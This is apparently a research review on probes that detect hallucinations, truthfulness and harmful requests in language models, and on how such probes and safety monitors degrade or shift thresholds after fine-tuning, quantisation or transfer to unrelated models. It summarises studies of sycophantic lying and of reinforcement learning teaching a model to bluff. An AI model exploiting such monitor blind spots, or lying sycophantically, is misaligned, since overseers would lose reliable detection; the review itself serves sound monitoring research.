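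The second test used Falcon-7B and followed *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024). Snyder and colleagues had models answer questions without a passage, and counted an answer as hallucinated if it didn't contain the reference answer. They trained small neural networks on information available before the first answer token was generated, including activations and the probabilities of possible next tokens. Their best detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.80.

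Laraspata and colleagues trained such networks on Falcon-7B's answers to TriviaQA and applied them to NQ-Swap. Networks that used the model's output logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) had an AUROC of 0.655 for hallucinations on TriviaQA but 0.517 for conflicts on NQ-Swap. Probes on attention and MLP activations were also near chance, occasionally reaching about 0.55.

They conclude that the activation patterns of hallucinations can't be fully reduced to those of conflicts. They also list using only one model per task as a limitation and call for comparisons across several models. Because the two directions used different models, neither model had both probes. We therefore can't tell whether a hallucination probe on Llama would have detected conflicts or a conflict probe on Falcon would have detected hallucinations.

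### Other explanations for the null result

Much more than the target changed between training and testing.

| | Conflict probe, training | Conflict probe, test | Hallucination probe, training | Hallucination probe, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B |
| Prompt | Passage and question | Question and finished answer | Question alone | Passage and question |
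| Who wrote the answer | No answer yet | Another model | Falcon-7B | No answer yet |
| Type of probe | Logistic regression | Same | Small neural network | Same |

A probe can fail when only the prompt or dataset changes and the target stays the same. This happened to the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues, the hallucination probes of Dubanowska and colleagues, and most of the conflict probes of Bae and colleagues. If a probe scores near 0.5 on a different target, that is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the two targets differently.

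By Laraspata and colleagues' reasoning, the prompts with hallucinated answers contain knowledge conflicts. If so, the first test was also a test of conflict detection, and the low score shows that a probe trained on altered passages doesn't detect conflicts caused by false answers. But if Llama hadn't learned the correct answers, there was no conflict for the probe to detect. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers needed to check which answers Llama had learned, but they assumed that it had learned accurate facts in training.

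HaluBench examples include a passage, but the prompt described for the test contains only a question and an answer. Without the passage, the model may lack the information needed to tell whether an answer is a hallucination.

The accuracy figures for the first test are even harder to interpret than the AUROCs. Mu-SHROOM contains only hallucinations, so accuracy on it is the share of answers the probe flags. A probe that flagged every answer in all three datasets would have accuracies of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.66. A probe that flagged nothing would average 0.34. If the reported curve gives the three datasets equal weight, its peaks near 0.65 could come from probes that flag almost everything, and its drop in the middle layers could come from probes that flag fewer answers.

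The same problem undermines the claim that the method is robust across 14 languages. That test used only Mu-SHROOM, so similar accuracies show only that the probe flags a similar share of answers in each language, not that it can distinguish hallucinations from correct answers in any of them.

In the second test, the hallucination probe scored only 0.655 on its own task, so it could hardly have scored much higher on knowledge conflicts, even if conflicts and hallucinations had produced identical patterns. The small peaks don't prove a connection. An AUROC of 0.55 is too high to be sampling noise, since the standard error at chance is about 0.006 with 4,746 examples in each class, but the activations for original and altered passages differ, and even an unrelated probe may separate them slightly. A fair comparison would use probes trained on shuffled labels to measure how far from 0.5 an unrelated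 probe usually scores.

The null result means that a conflict probe trained on NQ-Swap can't be used without adaptation to detect hallucination in Llama-3-8B, nor can a hallucination probe trained on TriviaQA be used that way to detect conflict in Falcon-7B. It is also evidence against a strong version of the original idea, in which both problems produce one dominant signal that any probe would find in any prompt. The signals may still overlap weakly, or only when the prompts match.

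The definitions of hallucination and knowledge conflict make complete overlap between their signals unlikely. Falcon-7B's wrong answers to TriviaQA were not knowledge conflicts, because there was no passage to conflict with, and a model can answer correctly despite a conflict. It is still an open question how much the signals overlap when both problems occur in the same kind of prompt.

### A study that could measure the overlap

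A better study would ask each model every question in the same prompt format, vary the passages so that conflicts and errors occur in different combinations, and let the model write its own answers.

| Passage contains | Model's answer without it | Conflict? | Likely reason for a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct | No | The model fails to use either source |
| False answer | Correct | Yes | It follows the passage |
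| Correct answer | The same false answer every time | Yes | It follows its memory |
| False answer | No consistent answer | No | It follows the passage |
| Nothing relevant | Correct | No | It errs despite knowing |
| Nothing relevant | No consistent answer | No | It guesses |

NQ-Swap with a check of the model's knowledge covers only the first two rows. With the third row added, following the passage no longer always means being wrong. The fourth row uses the same kind of altered passage as the second, but without a conflict. If a conflict probe gives the second and fourth rows equally high scores, it is detecting altered text rather than a clash with the model's memory.

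The researcher would then carry out these steps for each model:

1. Ask every question several times without a passage, to find out what the model has memorised.
2. Add the passages, collect the model's answers, and label each one for conflict, source and truth. A separate label can record whether the passage supports the answer.
3. Select equal numbers of true and false answers with a conflict, and the same numbers without one.
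4. Train a conflict probe and an error probe on the same questions. Use logistic regression for both, with the same token position, candidate layers and regularisation settings.
5. Score both probes on both labels, using held-out questions.
6. Repeat the scoring with probes trained on shuffled labels, and again on a second dataset with a different format.

The balancing in step 3 prevents a false positive. In the NQ-Swap results above, Llama-3-8B gave the memorised answer to about 27% of the altered passages. Count its other answers as wrong, and suppose that it answers 90% of the questions with original passages correctly. With 100 passages of each kind, there would be 83 errors, 73 of them with a conflict, and 117 correct answers, 27 of them with a conflict. A detector that knew only whether there was a conflict would have an AUROC for errors of

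0.5 · (1 + 73/83 − 27/117) = 0.82

That detector can't separate a right answer from a wrong one when both involve a conflict, even though it looks good at detecting hallucination. With the balanced selection, it would score 0.5.

Step 5 gives four AUROCs per model. The overlap for errors is then

(conflict probe's AUROC on errors − 0.5) / (error probe's AUROC on errors − 0.5)

and the overlap for conflicts swaps the roles. If the error probe scores 0.80 on errors and the conflict probe scores 0.55 on them, the overlap is 0.17. If the conflict probe scores 0.75, it is 0.83. The denominator also shows whether there was anything to find. If the error probe itself scores close to 0.5, the study can't measure an overlap for that model. With 250 held-out answers in each of the four groups, the standard error of an AUROC at chance would be about 0.02, which is small enough to tell these two outcomes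 apart.

The second dataset in step 6 lets us distinguish the effect of changing the target from the effect of changing the format. Suppose the conflict probe scores 0.90 on conflicts in its own format, but only 0.56 on conflicts and 0.55 on errors in the new format. We then can't conclude anything about hallucination from the low score on errors, because the probe no longer detects conflicts either.

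Matched pretrained-only and tuned models from several families would again be the best models to test. Qwen3 and Ministral-3 are good candidates because further training changed their reliance on memory in opposite directions. The researcher should calculate the overlap within each model before comparing or averaging. Otherwise, a strong overlap in one family and none in another would look like a moderate overlap in both, and someone might use a conflict probe to catch hallucinations in a model where it doesn't detect them.

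## Reusing a probe after the model has been tuned or compressed

A team with a working hallucination probe on Llama-3.1-8B may switch to the instruction-tuned version, or to a 4-bit copy that runs on cheaper hardware. If the old probe still works, the team doesn't have to label new answers. This is the easiest case of probe transfer because the new model starts from the original model's weights. It has the same width and number of layers, and its weights may have changed too little to disturb the direction the probe relies on.

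*The Truth Stays in the Family* found that two image-and-text models built on Vicuna-7B had attention weights close to the original's. Their distance from Vicuna-7B, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the summed squared differences), averaged about 0.03, compared with about 1.01 for the unrelated Mistral-7B.

Even a small change in the weights can cause trouble, in one of three ways:

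| Outcome | Old probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is gone | Lower | Also lower | Another layer or another kind of detector |
| The signal has moved | Lower | About as high as before | Refitting, or mapping the new activations back to the old ones |
| Only the scale of the scores has moved | About the same | About the same | A new threshold |

In the last case, AUROC gives no warning. The damage shows only in how many correct answers the probe flags at its old threshold.

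### Truth directions before and after instruction tuning

Du and colleagues trained truthfulness probes on the pretrained-only versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. They used mass-mean probes, whose weights t are the difference between two averages:

t = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

p = sigmoid(t·h)

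They computed t from five sets of short true and false statements and tested it on a sixth. These are the accuracies on the tuned models, in percent:

| Test statements | Llama, own probe | Llama, parent's probe | Mistral, own probe | Mistral, parent's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
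| Animal classes | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Element symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

The parent model's probe never scores more than 2.3 points below the tuned model's own probe, and it scores higher in seven of the 12 comparisons. On Mistral, it comes within 0.1 points of the tuned model's probe on cities and scores 4.7 points higher on translations.

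It is odd for an imported probe to win, but its direction isn't necessarily better. The formula has no offset b, so the probe classifies a statement as true whenever t·h is above zero. If zero is a poor cutoff for the tuned model's own probe, that probe will be less accurate even if it ranks the statements well. AUROC would show whether the imported direction is better, but Du and colleagues report only accuracy.

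They had also planned to include a version of Mistral tuned only on example responses, but left it out after its results were no better than guessing. This model might have been a counterexample, if tuning had destroyed the signal, but the results could also have come from a mistake in extracting the activations. The evidence for transfer therefore comes from two model families, tested on statements given to the models rather than generated by them.

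Instruction tuning changes the refusal direction more than the truthfulness direction, which makes sense because it teaches models when to refuse. When Du and colleagues added the tuned Llama's own refusal direction to its activations, the model refused all of the harmless requests they tried. Adding the parent model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Tuning a model specifically to reduce hallucinations might likewise change the direction a hallucination probe uses.

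### Inherited attention heads

*The Truth Stays in the Family* tests whether the same attention heads carry the signal in a parent model and its descendants. The researchers trained a small probe for each head to distinguish answers that fit the supplied context from hallucinated ones, and used the probe's validation accuracy as the head's score. Within the Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, the scores of parent and descendants correlated at 0.77 to 0.98. When the two models' probes used different datasets, the correlation was still 0.51 to 0.64 within the Vicuna family, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and Mistral.

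Each model had its own probes, so this result shows only that the useful heads stay in the same places. Someone refitting a probe could start with the layers and heads that worked in the parent model.

The paper's explanation is that training mostly changes the early layers, while the truthful heads lie deeper. The evidence that these heads lie deeper is weak. In one descendant, 16 of the 20 best heads (80%) were in layers 10 to 31, but those layers contain 69% of all heads.

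### Falsehoods that tuning moves away

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that tuning separates sycophantic lying from other kinds of falsehood. They asked a model science and maths questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as sycophantic lying.

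A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained-only versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the chat versions, a probe trained the same way reached only 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger. The larger chat model still contained a signal for sycophantic lying, since a probe trained on all kinds of falsehood together detected it well, but that signal no longer lay along the direction that separates ordinary true statements from false ones.

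This is compatible with Du and colleagues' results. Ying and colleagues trained and tested each probe within one model, so they didn't test transfer from parent to descendant. They also used each model's own sycophantic answers, so the test data changed along with the model. A probe from the pretrained-only model could stay accurate on cities and translations but miss a chat model's sycophantic errors, and checking the probe only on plain facts would not reveal this.

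In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues describe a similar pattern for activations in general. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, and found that the parent model's features stay relevant after tuning but their distribution changes.

### Why a rotated direction may do no harm

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how far a direction moves when a model is trained further and how much performance the old probe loses. The probes detect harmful requests, not hallucinations. Tsatsos trained them on four pretrained-only models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 series and applied them to two descendants of each: the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the parent on 800,000 examples curated with its much larger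 model R1.

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main dataset. Geometry helps explain the small change. If the new direction is θ degrees from the old one, a probe along the old direction still captures a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. At 30 degrees that is 87%. For two normal distributions of scores with means two standard deviations apart, AUROC would fall only from 0.92 to 0.89.

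The distilled models lost even less than this, because part of the rotation was into directions along which the prompts barely differ. Ying and colleagues use a measure of similarity that takes this into account. For two probes u and v,

similarity = uᵀΣv / sqrt(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so directions with little variation count for little. It explained 98% of the variance in how well probes carried over from one kind of falsehood to another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A large angle between two probes is therefore weak evidence that the old one has stopped working.

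Tsatsos' probes may have succeeded partly by detecting alarming words in the prompts, which are the same for both models. On a second dataset, the probes beat the text-only baseline by as little as 0.03, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### LoRA, QLoRA and quantisation

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses, also in safety monitors rather than hallucination probes. The monitors detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained them on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already instruction-tuned, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. These included quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits; LoRA, which trains small added matrices; and QLoRA, which does the same on a 4-bit copy of the model.

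| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of probes losing 0.05 or more | Share ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

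The contrast makes sense because quantisation is meant to preserve what the model does, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. The contrast held in both models, although only Qwen was tested with every type of quantisation. Quantised copies still need checks because observer probes have lost more performance than this when moved between precisions.

The losses also depended heavily on what the probe detected. The probe for personal data lost 0.05 or more in 57% of cases, and the one for unsafe requests in only 8%. Training on privacy did the most damage to the probe for personal data, but training on safety left the probe for unsafe requests fairly stable, so tuning does not always do much damage to probes for whatever it trains.

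In most of these cases the signal had moved rather than disappeared. Duan refitted probes on the updated activations in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half its loss or ended above 0.70, and most damaged probes had never fallen below 0.70. Average recovery was still good. The probe for personal data returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, from an original 0.855.

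Duan's figures probably overstate the risk for a carefully chosen probe, because they pool six fixed layers, including some that nobody would pick for a given task.

### When only the threshold fails

Suppose a probe's scores, before the sigmoid, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for correct answers and 2 for hallucinations. The team sets the threshold at 1.645, which 5% of correct answers exceed. An update then adds 0.363 to every score. AUROC stays the same because the answers keep their order. But correct answers that used to score above 1.645 − 0.363 = 1.282 now exceed the threshold, so the probe flags 10% of correct answers instead of 5%.

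| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correct answers flagged | 5% | 10% |
| Hallucinations flagged | 64% | 76% |
| False alarms per 1,000 answers, if 10% are hallucinations | 45 | 90 |
| Share of flagged answers that are hallucinations | 59% | 46% |

Raising the threshold to 2.008 restores all the original figures. With a stricter threshold, the same shift increases the false-alarm rate by a larger factor. If the team had allowed false alarms on only 1% of correct answers, the rate would have risen to 2.5%. Multiplying all the scores by 1.2 would have a similar effect, raising the 1% rate to 2.6%, again without changing the AUROC.

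Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in practice, again with probes for harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, updated the model, and counted again. In 18 combinations of update and dataset, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. These are five of the 18:

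| Update | False-alarm rate, multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 to Instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B to Instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Instruct | 2.2 | 41.1% → 53.5% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

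In the first row, the average rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor of 17.4 differs from the ratio of these two averages because it is itself an average over many random splits of the data. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because the probe misses about half of what it used to catch, while the drop in false alarms looks like an improvement.

Qwen2.5-7B did fairly well, with a rate of about 1.6% instead of 1%. But Shire and Kim mention a study by Saswat Das and Ferdinando Fioretto in which probes moved between the same two Qwen models lost accuracy at most layers. Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, so the results may be compatible.

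Once a model had learned from example responses, further post-training barely changed the rate. Shire and Kim used chat templates for these later steps, but gave most models raw text when comparing pretrained-only models with tuned ones. The prompt format could therefore explain why the step from pretrained-only to tuned appears riskier.

Most of the damage comes from changes in the average and spread of the scores. If harmless prompts had mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0 before the update, and μ1 and σ1 after it, then Shire and Kim's model predicts that an old score x becomes

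μ1 + (x − μ0) · σ1/σ0

In 90% of 63 cases with predictions registered in advance, this approach predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5. Allowing only for the shift in the mean did so in 73%.

### How much applies to hallucination probes

The closest evidence comes from *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning can teach a model to bluff. Its probe predicts, at the last prompt token, whether the model has enough information to derive the answer. On one starting model, the probe was 99% accurate, with positive scores meaning "derivable". After ten training runs in which the model's honesty collapsed, average scores were between +2 and +13 for problems with no derivable answer and between +22 and +27 for problems with one. At the original cutoff of zero, the probe would classify a typical problem of either kind as derivable. But its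 AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so a new cutoff would restore most of its usefulness.

Shire and Kim also cite an anonymous submission about probes that predict the errors of vision-language models. There too, post-training mostly shifted the scores and left the ranking intact. Threshold drift therefore seems likely to affect hallucination probes as well, though we can't infer its size from the drift in safety monitors.

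I am less confident that a hallucination probe will keep its AUROC as well as Shire and Kim's probes did. Their probes process prompts, and a harmful prompt is still harmful after the model is updated. A hallucination probe usually processes the model's own answers, which the update also changes. In 12 cases where Duan compared the two kinds of probe, probes on responses lost 0.082 and probes on prompts lost 0.030.

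Refitting a probe after fine-tuning gives mixed results. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on question-answering data, using LoRA and two similar methods, then trained new hallucination probes on the tuned models. The probes did not consistently improve, but detectors based on the models' outputs mostly did, by up to about 14% in AUROC, although the models' accuracy rose by only a few points. Hu and colleagues link the better detection to answers of more uniform length. After fine-tuning, a team should therefore compare its probe with a simple confidence score again, even if the probe did better before.

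### What to check after an update

The cheapest checks come first, and the later ones may turn out to be unnecessary.

1. **Rescore the old data.** Run the stored questions and answers through the updated model, without changing the text, and apply the old probe. The answers are as true or false as they were before, so this needs no new labels. (Labels for what a model knows, or for whether it will go wrong, do expire.) Compare both the AUROC and the share of correct answers above the old threshold. If users will meet the new model through a chat template, repeat the test with that template.

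2. **Recalibrate.** If AUROC has held but the false-alarm rate has moved, choose a new threshold from the new scores of the stored correct answers. In nine of Shire and Kim's cases, doing this with 1,000 harmless prompts brought the rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe then caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. A small dataset makes the threshold unreliable too: with 1,000 correct answers and a 1% target, only about ten lie above it, and chance alone would change that number by about three. Hallucinations mislabelled as correct can also push the threshold too high. Finally, label a sample of the updated model's own answers and check the rate on those, because they may differ in length and style from the stored ones.

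3. **Refit.** If AUROC has fallen by more than the noise, on either the stored answers or the new ones, label more of the updated model's answers and train a new probe, starting at the parent's best layer. A map between the two models' activations is worth trying first if labels are expensive, but it still needs a threshold check. Shire and Kim found that one common type of map left the false-alarm rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in every case they tried. If the refitted probe does no better than the old one, sweep the other layers before concluding that the signal is gone.

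## Moving a probe to an unrelated model

A tuned or compressed copy of a model keeps most of the original's weights, so a probe trained on the original often still works on the copy. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B share no weights, and a probe trained on one is useless on the other until a researcher translates between their activations. The researcher can either describe each answer in terms that mean the same in both models or learn a mapping from one model's activations to the other's.

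### Why the weights don't carry over

A probe can't be applied to a model whose activations have a different width. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, while an activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, so w·h can't be computed. Mistral-7B has the same width as Llama-3.1-8B, so the dot product is defined, but the entries in its activations don't correspond to those in Llama's.

They don't correspond because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Take a rotation matrix R and multiply every vector in the stream by it. Then replace each block's input weights W with WRᵀ. The block computes

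(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

which is what it computed before, because RᵀR is the identity matrix. Rotating each block's output by R as well keeps the running total consistent. The normalisation in these models divides a vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation doesn't change, and its separate scale for each entry can move into W. The rotated network therefore writes exactly the same text, and training has little reason to settle on the same axes twice.

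Suppose model A's activations have two entries, and model B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). A's probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so its score is the first entry. The last column gives the angle between each answer's activation and that of a reference text, which is (1, 1) in A and (−1, 1) in B.

| Answer | In A | In B | A's probe on A | A's probe on B | Angle to reference, both models |
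|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 | 18° |
| Hallucination 2 | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 72° |
| Correct 1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 | 108° |
| Correct 2 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 | 162° |

The probe's AUROC is 1.0 on model A and 0.5 on model B, although B separates the answers just as well. A probe with w = (0, 1) would be perfect on B. The angles between the answers and the reference text are the same in both models, so a rule that flags every answer less than 90 degrees from the reference text works in both.

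### Describing an answer by its angles

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) chose a set of reference examples, called anchors, and described every other example by its cosine similarity to each anchor. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), this let them join parts of networks with different training seeds or architectures without training a connection between them.

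Bakker and Louizos applied the method to probes on language models, using angles instead of cosines:

angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

For one layer l, the description of an example x is

r(x) = [angle(h_l(x), h_l(a_1)), …, angle(h_l(x), h_l(a_k))]

where a_1 to a_k are the anchors. It has k numbers however wide the model is. Using it still means choosing matching layers in the two models, so their main method first joins the activations from all L layers end to end:

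g(x) = [h_0(x), h_1(x), …, h_(L−1)(x)]

R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a_1)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))]

For Llama-3.1-8B, g has 131,072 numbers, and with 300 anchors R has 300. The layers are concatenated without rescaling, so those with the largest activations, usually the later ones, have the most influence on the angle. In the reported tests, single layers chosen on validation data did not consistently beat the concatenated layers.

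To move a probe from model A to model B, a researcher runs the same anchor texts through both models, trains logistic regression on A's angles, and applies it unchanged to B's, without needing labels from B. The probe would transfer perfectly if B were a rotated copy of A, but separately trained models are not exact rotations of each other, so only an experiment can show whether their angles are similar enough for the probe to work.

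### How much survives the move

For trivia and safety, Bakker and Louizos used six instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. For maths they used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B, because several of the first six solved too few problems. They used 300 anchors for trivia and maths and 600 for safety. The trivia probes predicted the correct option in a two-choice question. The safety probes predicted whether a safety classifier would flag the model's response, and the maths probes predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether it was correct.

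These AUROCs are averaged over the models. The transferred score is the average over all probes from other models in the pool, and the last column is the share of the anchored probe's margin over 0.5 that remains after transfer.

| Dataset | Own ordinary probe | Own anchored probe | Transferred anchored probe | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | over 99% |
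| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | over 99% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 58% |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 69% |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 84% |
| MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 79% |

Switching to angles barely reduces the probe's performance within a model, and on maths it improves it. Moving the probe to an unrelated model loses little performance on SciQ and MMLU but much more on TruthfulQA. The paper's main result, that transferred probes keep at least 85% of the margin, is an average over the datasets in each setting. It also assumes that the researcher first picks the source model whose probe transfers best from among the other labelled models. Even with that choice, transferred probes keep 59% of the margin on TruthfulQA and 81% on BeaverTails.

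The loss is larger at a fixed false-alarm rate. At a threshold that flags 10% of safe BeaverTails responses, a model's own anchored probe detects 82% of the unsafe ones, while a transferred probe detects 55%.

Ordinary probes moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B provide a baseline for the anchors. These are the averages over both directions.

| Task | Raw weights | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
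| Trivia | 0.480 | 0.940 |
| Safety of the model's response | 0.497 | 0.744 |
| A/B question about whether that response is safe | 0.639 | 0.843 |

Most of the apparent transfer in the 0.639 score comes from predicting which letter the model will choose, a task on which the raw probes averaged 0.735. They averaged 0.543 on the safety label itself. Individual raw scores across the three tasks ranged from 0.196 to 0.790. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, so an unrelated probe can line up with the classes, or with their reverse, by chance. A single good score between two models is therefore weak evidence of transfer.

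Anchors don't always make probes transfer well in both directions between two models either. On BeaverTails, the anchored probe from Llama scored 0.829 on Mistral, but the one from Mistral scored 0.429 on Llama.

### Predicting the right option is not predicting an error

The trivia label is the position of the correct option, which is the same for every model, but a hallucination label depends on the model's own errors.

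A probe can do well on the trivia task just by detecting which letter the model is about to choose. With two balanced options, that alone gives an AUROC about equal to the model's accuracy. The six models' average accuracy was 95.8% on SciQ, 87.4% on MMLU and 68.8% on TruthfulQA. The transferred probes had somewhat higher AUROCs of 0.992, 0.959 and 0.725, as one would expect if they also detected how strongly the model favoured its choice. Probes trained to predict the chosen letter transferred almost perfectly, scoring 0.970 or better on all the trivia datasets.

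This would also explain two other results. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, probes transferred better the more accurate the new model was, with a rank correlation of 0.976. In a test on Llama models of different sizes, a probe from the 1B model scored 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on the 70B one. A probe that follows the model's own preference should score higher on the larger model, because that model's preference is usually right. In the other direction, the 70B model's probe scored 0.505 on the 1B model.

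A probe that follows the model's preference can never flag the model's errors, so even high trivia scores are weak evidence that hallucination probes transfer. The maths result is more relevant, because the label depends on each model's own solution. But hard problems tend to be hard for every model, so part of the 0.752 may come from recognising difficulty.

### Failures in models where the signal exists

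Bakker and Louizos also tested models from families outside the original pools, choosing the source probe beforehand. The first number in each cell is the AUROC of an anchored probe trained on the new model, and the second is the AUROC of the transferred probe.

| New model | Trivia | Toxic-chat | BeaverTails | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.95 → 0.79 | in the original pool |
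| Gemma-3-12B | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.87 → 0.73 | 0.86 → 0.63 | in the original pool |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.73 → 0.67 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.79 → 0.52 |

The BeaverTails scores are very noisy. These models gave unsafe responses to between 1.0% and 4.8% of the prompts, or about two to ten cases in a test set of 200.

The failure on maths is harder to dismiss, because the transferred scores barely varied between runs. Bakker and Louizos suggest that GPT-OSS-20B's mixture-of-experts architecture may contribute. It may also matter that they ran it as a reasoning model, so its first 128 tokens were probably private reasoning, whereas the source models began writing a solution straight away. Comparing the models at the start of their final answers would help separate the two explanations.

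The paper attributes the poor transfer on TruthfulQA mainly to Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on that model, although its own probe was strong. But leaving it out raises the overall average only from 0.725 to about 0.78, still well below 0.891.

An easily computed warning that a probe will transfer poorly would be valuable, so they tested whether the similarity between two models could provide one. They measured how similarly the models arrange the anchors by correlating the angles between every pair of anchors. This similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.15 to 0.27 with how well probes transferred, depending on the measure of transfer, and almost no correlation on Toxic-chat.

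### How much geometry the models share

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that capable models converge in which examples they represent as similar. Bakker and Louizos tested this without a probe. They hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them between two models, using only the angles among the anchors in each model. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. The share reached 46.8% on Toxic-chat for models from the same family, but was 5.3% for models from different families.

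Separately trained models therefore share some of their geometry, but they don't necessarily share axes or neurons, or compute the answer in the same way. Two models that process the same prompts will probably both represent questions about poisons close together, and a probe can rely on this without detecting anything about the model's own behaviour. A text-only baseline, or a comparison restricted to answers to the same question, would help rule that out.

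### Learning a mapping instead

Sharma and colleagues provide more direct evidence on hallucination. The 896 numbers with which their detector describes an answer mean different things in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore collected paired responses and fitted a ridge regression, which finds the matrix M that minimises

Σ |M·z_B − z_A|² + λ|M|²

where z_A and z_B are the two models' descriptions of a pair and λ limits the size of the entries in M. They then applied A's detector to M·z_B.

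| Transfer | Dataset | New model's own detector | With mapping | Without mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 |
| Qwen to Llama | TyDiQA-GP | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 |
| Llama to Qwen | TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 |
| Llama to Qwen | TyDiQA-GP | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 |

Mapping lowers the detectors' scores by 0.018 to 0.060. The labels mark hallucinated answers. The mapped detectors had within-question AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.85, so question difficulty can't explain the result. The mapping never uses the labels, so it can't have learned to detect hallucination by itself. This is the best evidence so far that hallucination signals in unrelated models correspond, although it covers only two models and two datasets.

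Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, introduced ACT-ViT, which divides the detector into a part for each model and a part that all models share. It treats the activations as an image, with layers and tokens as the two sides and the entries of each activation as the colours. It works in three steps:

1. Pooling reduces the layers to eight and fixes the number of tokens at 100.
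2. An adapter, which is a single matrix for each model, converts every activation to a common width.
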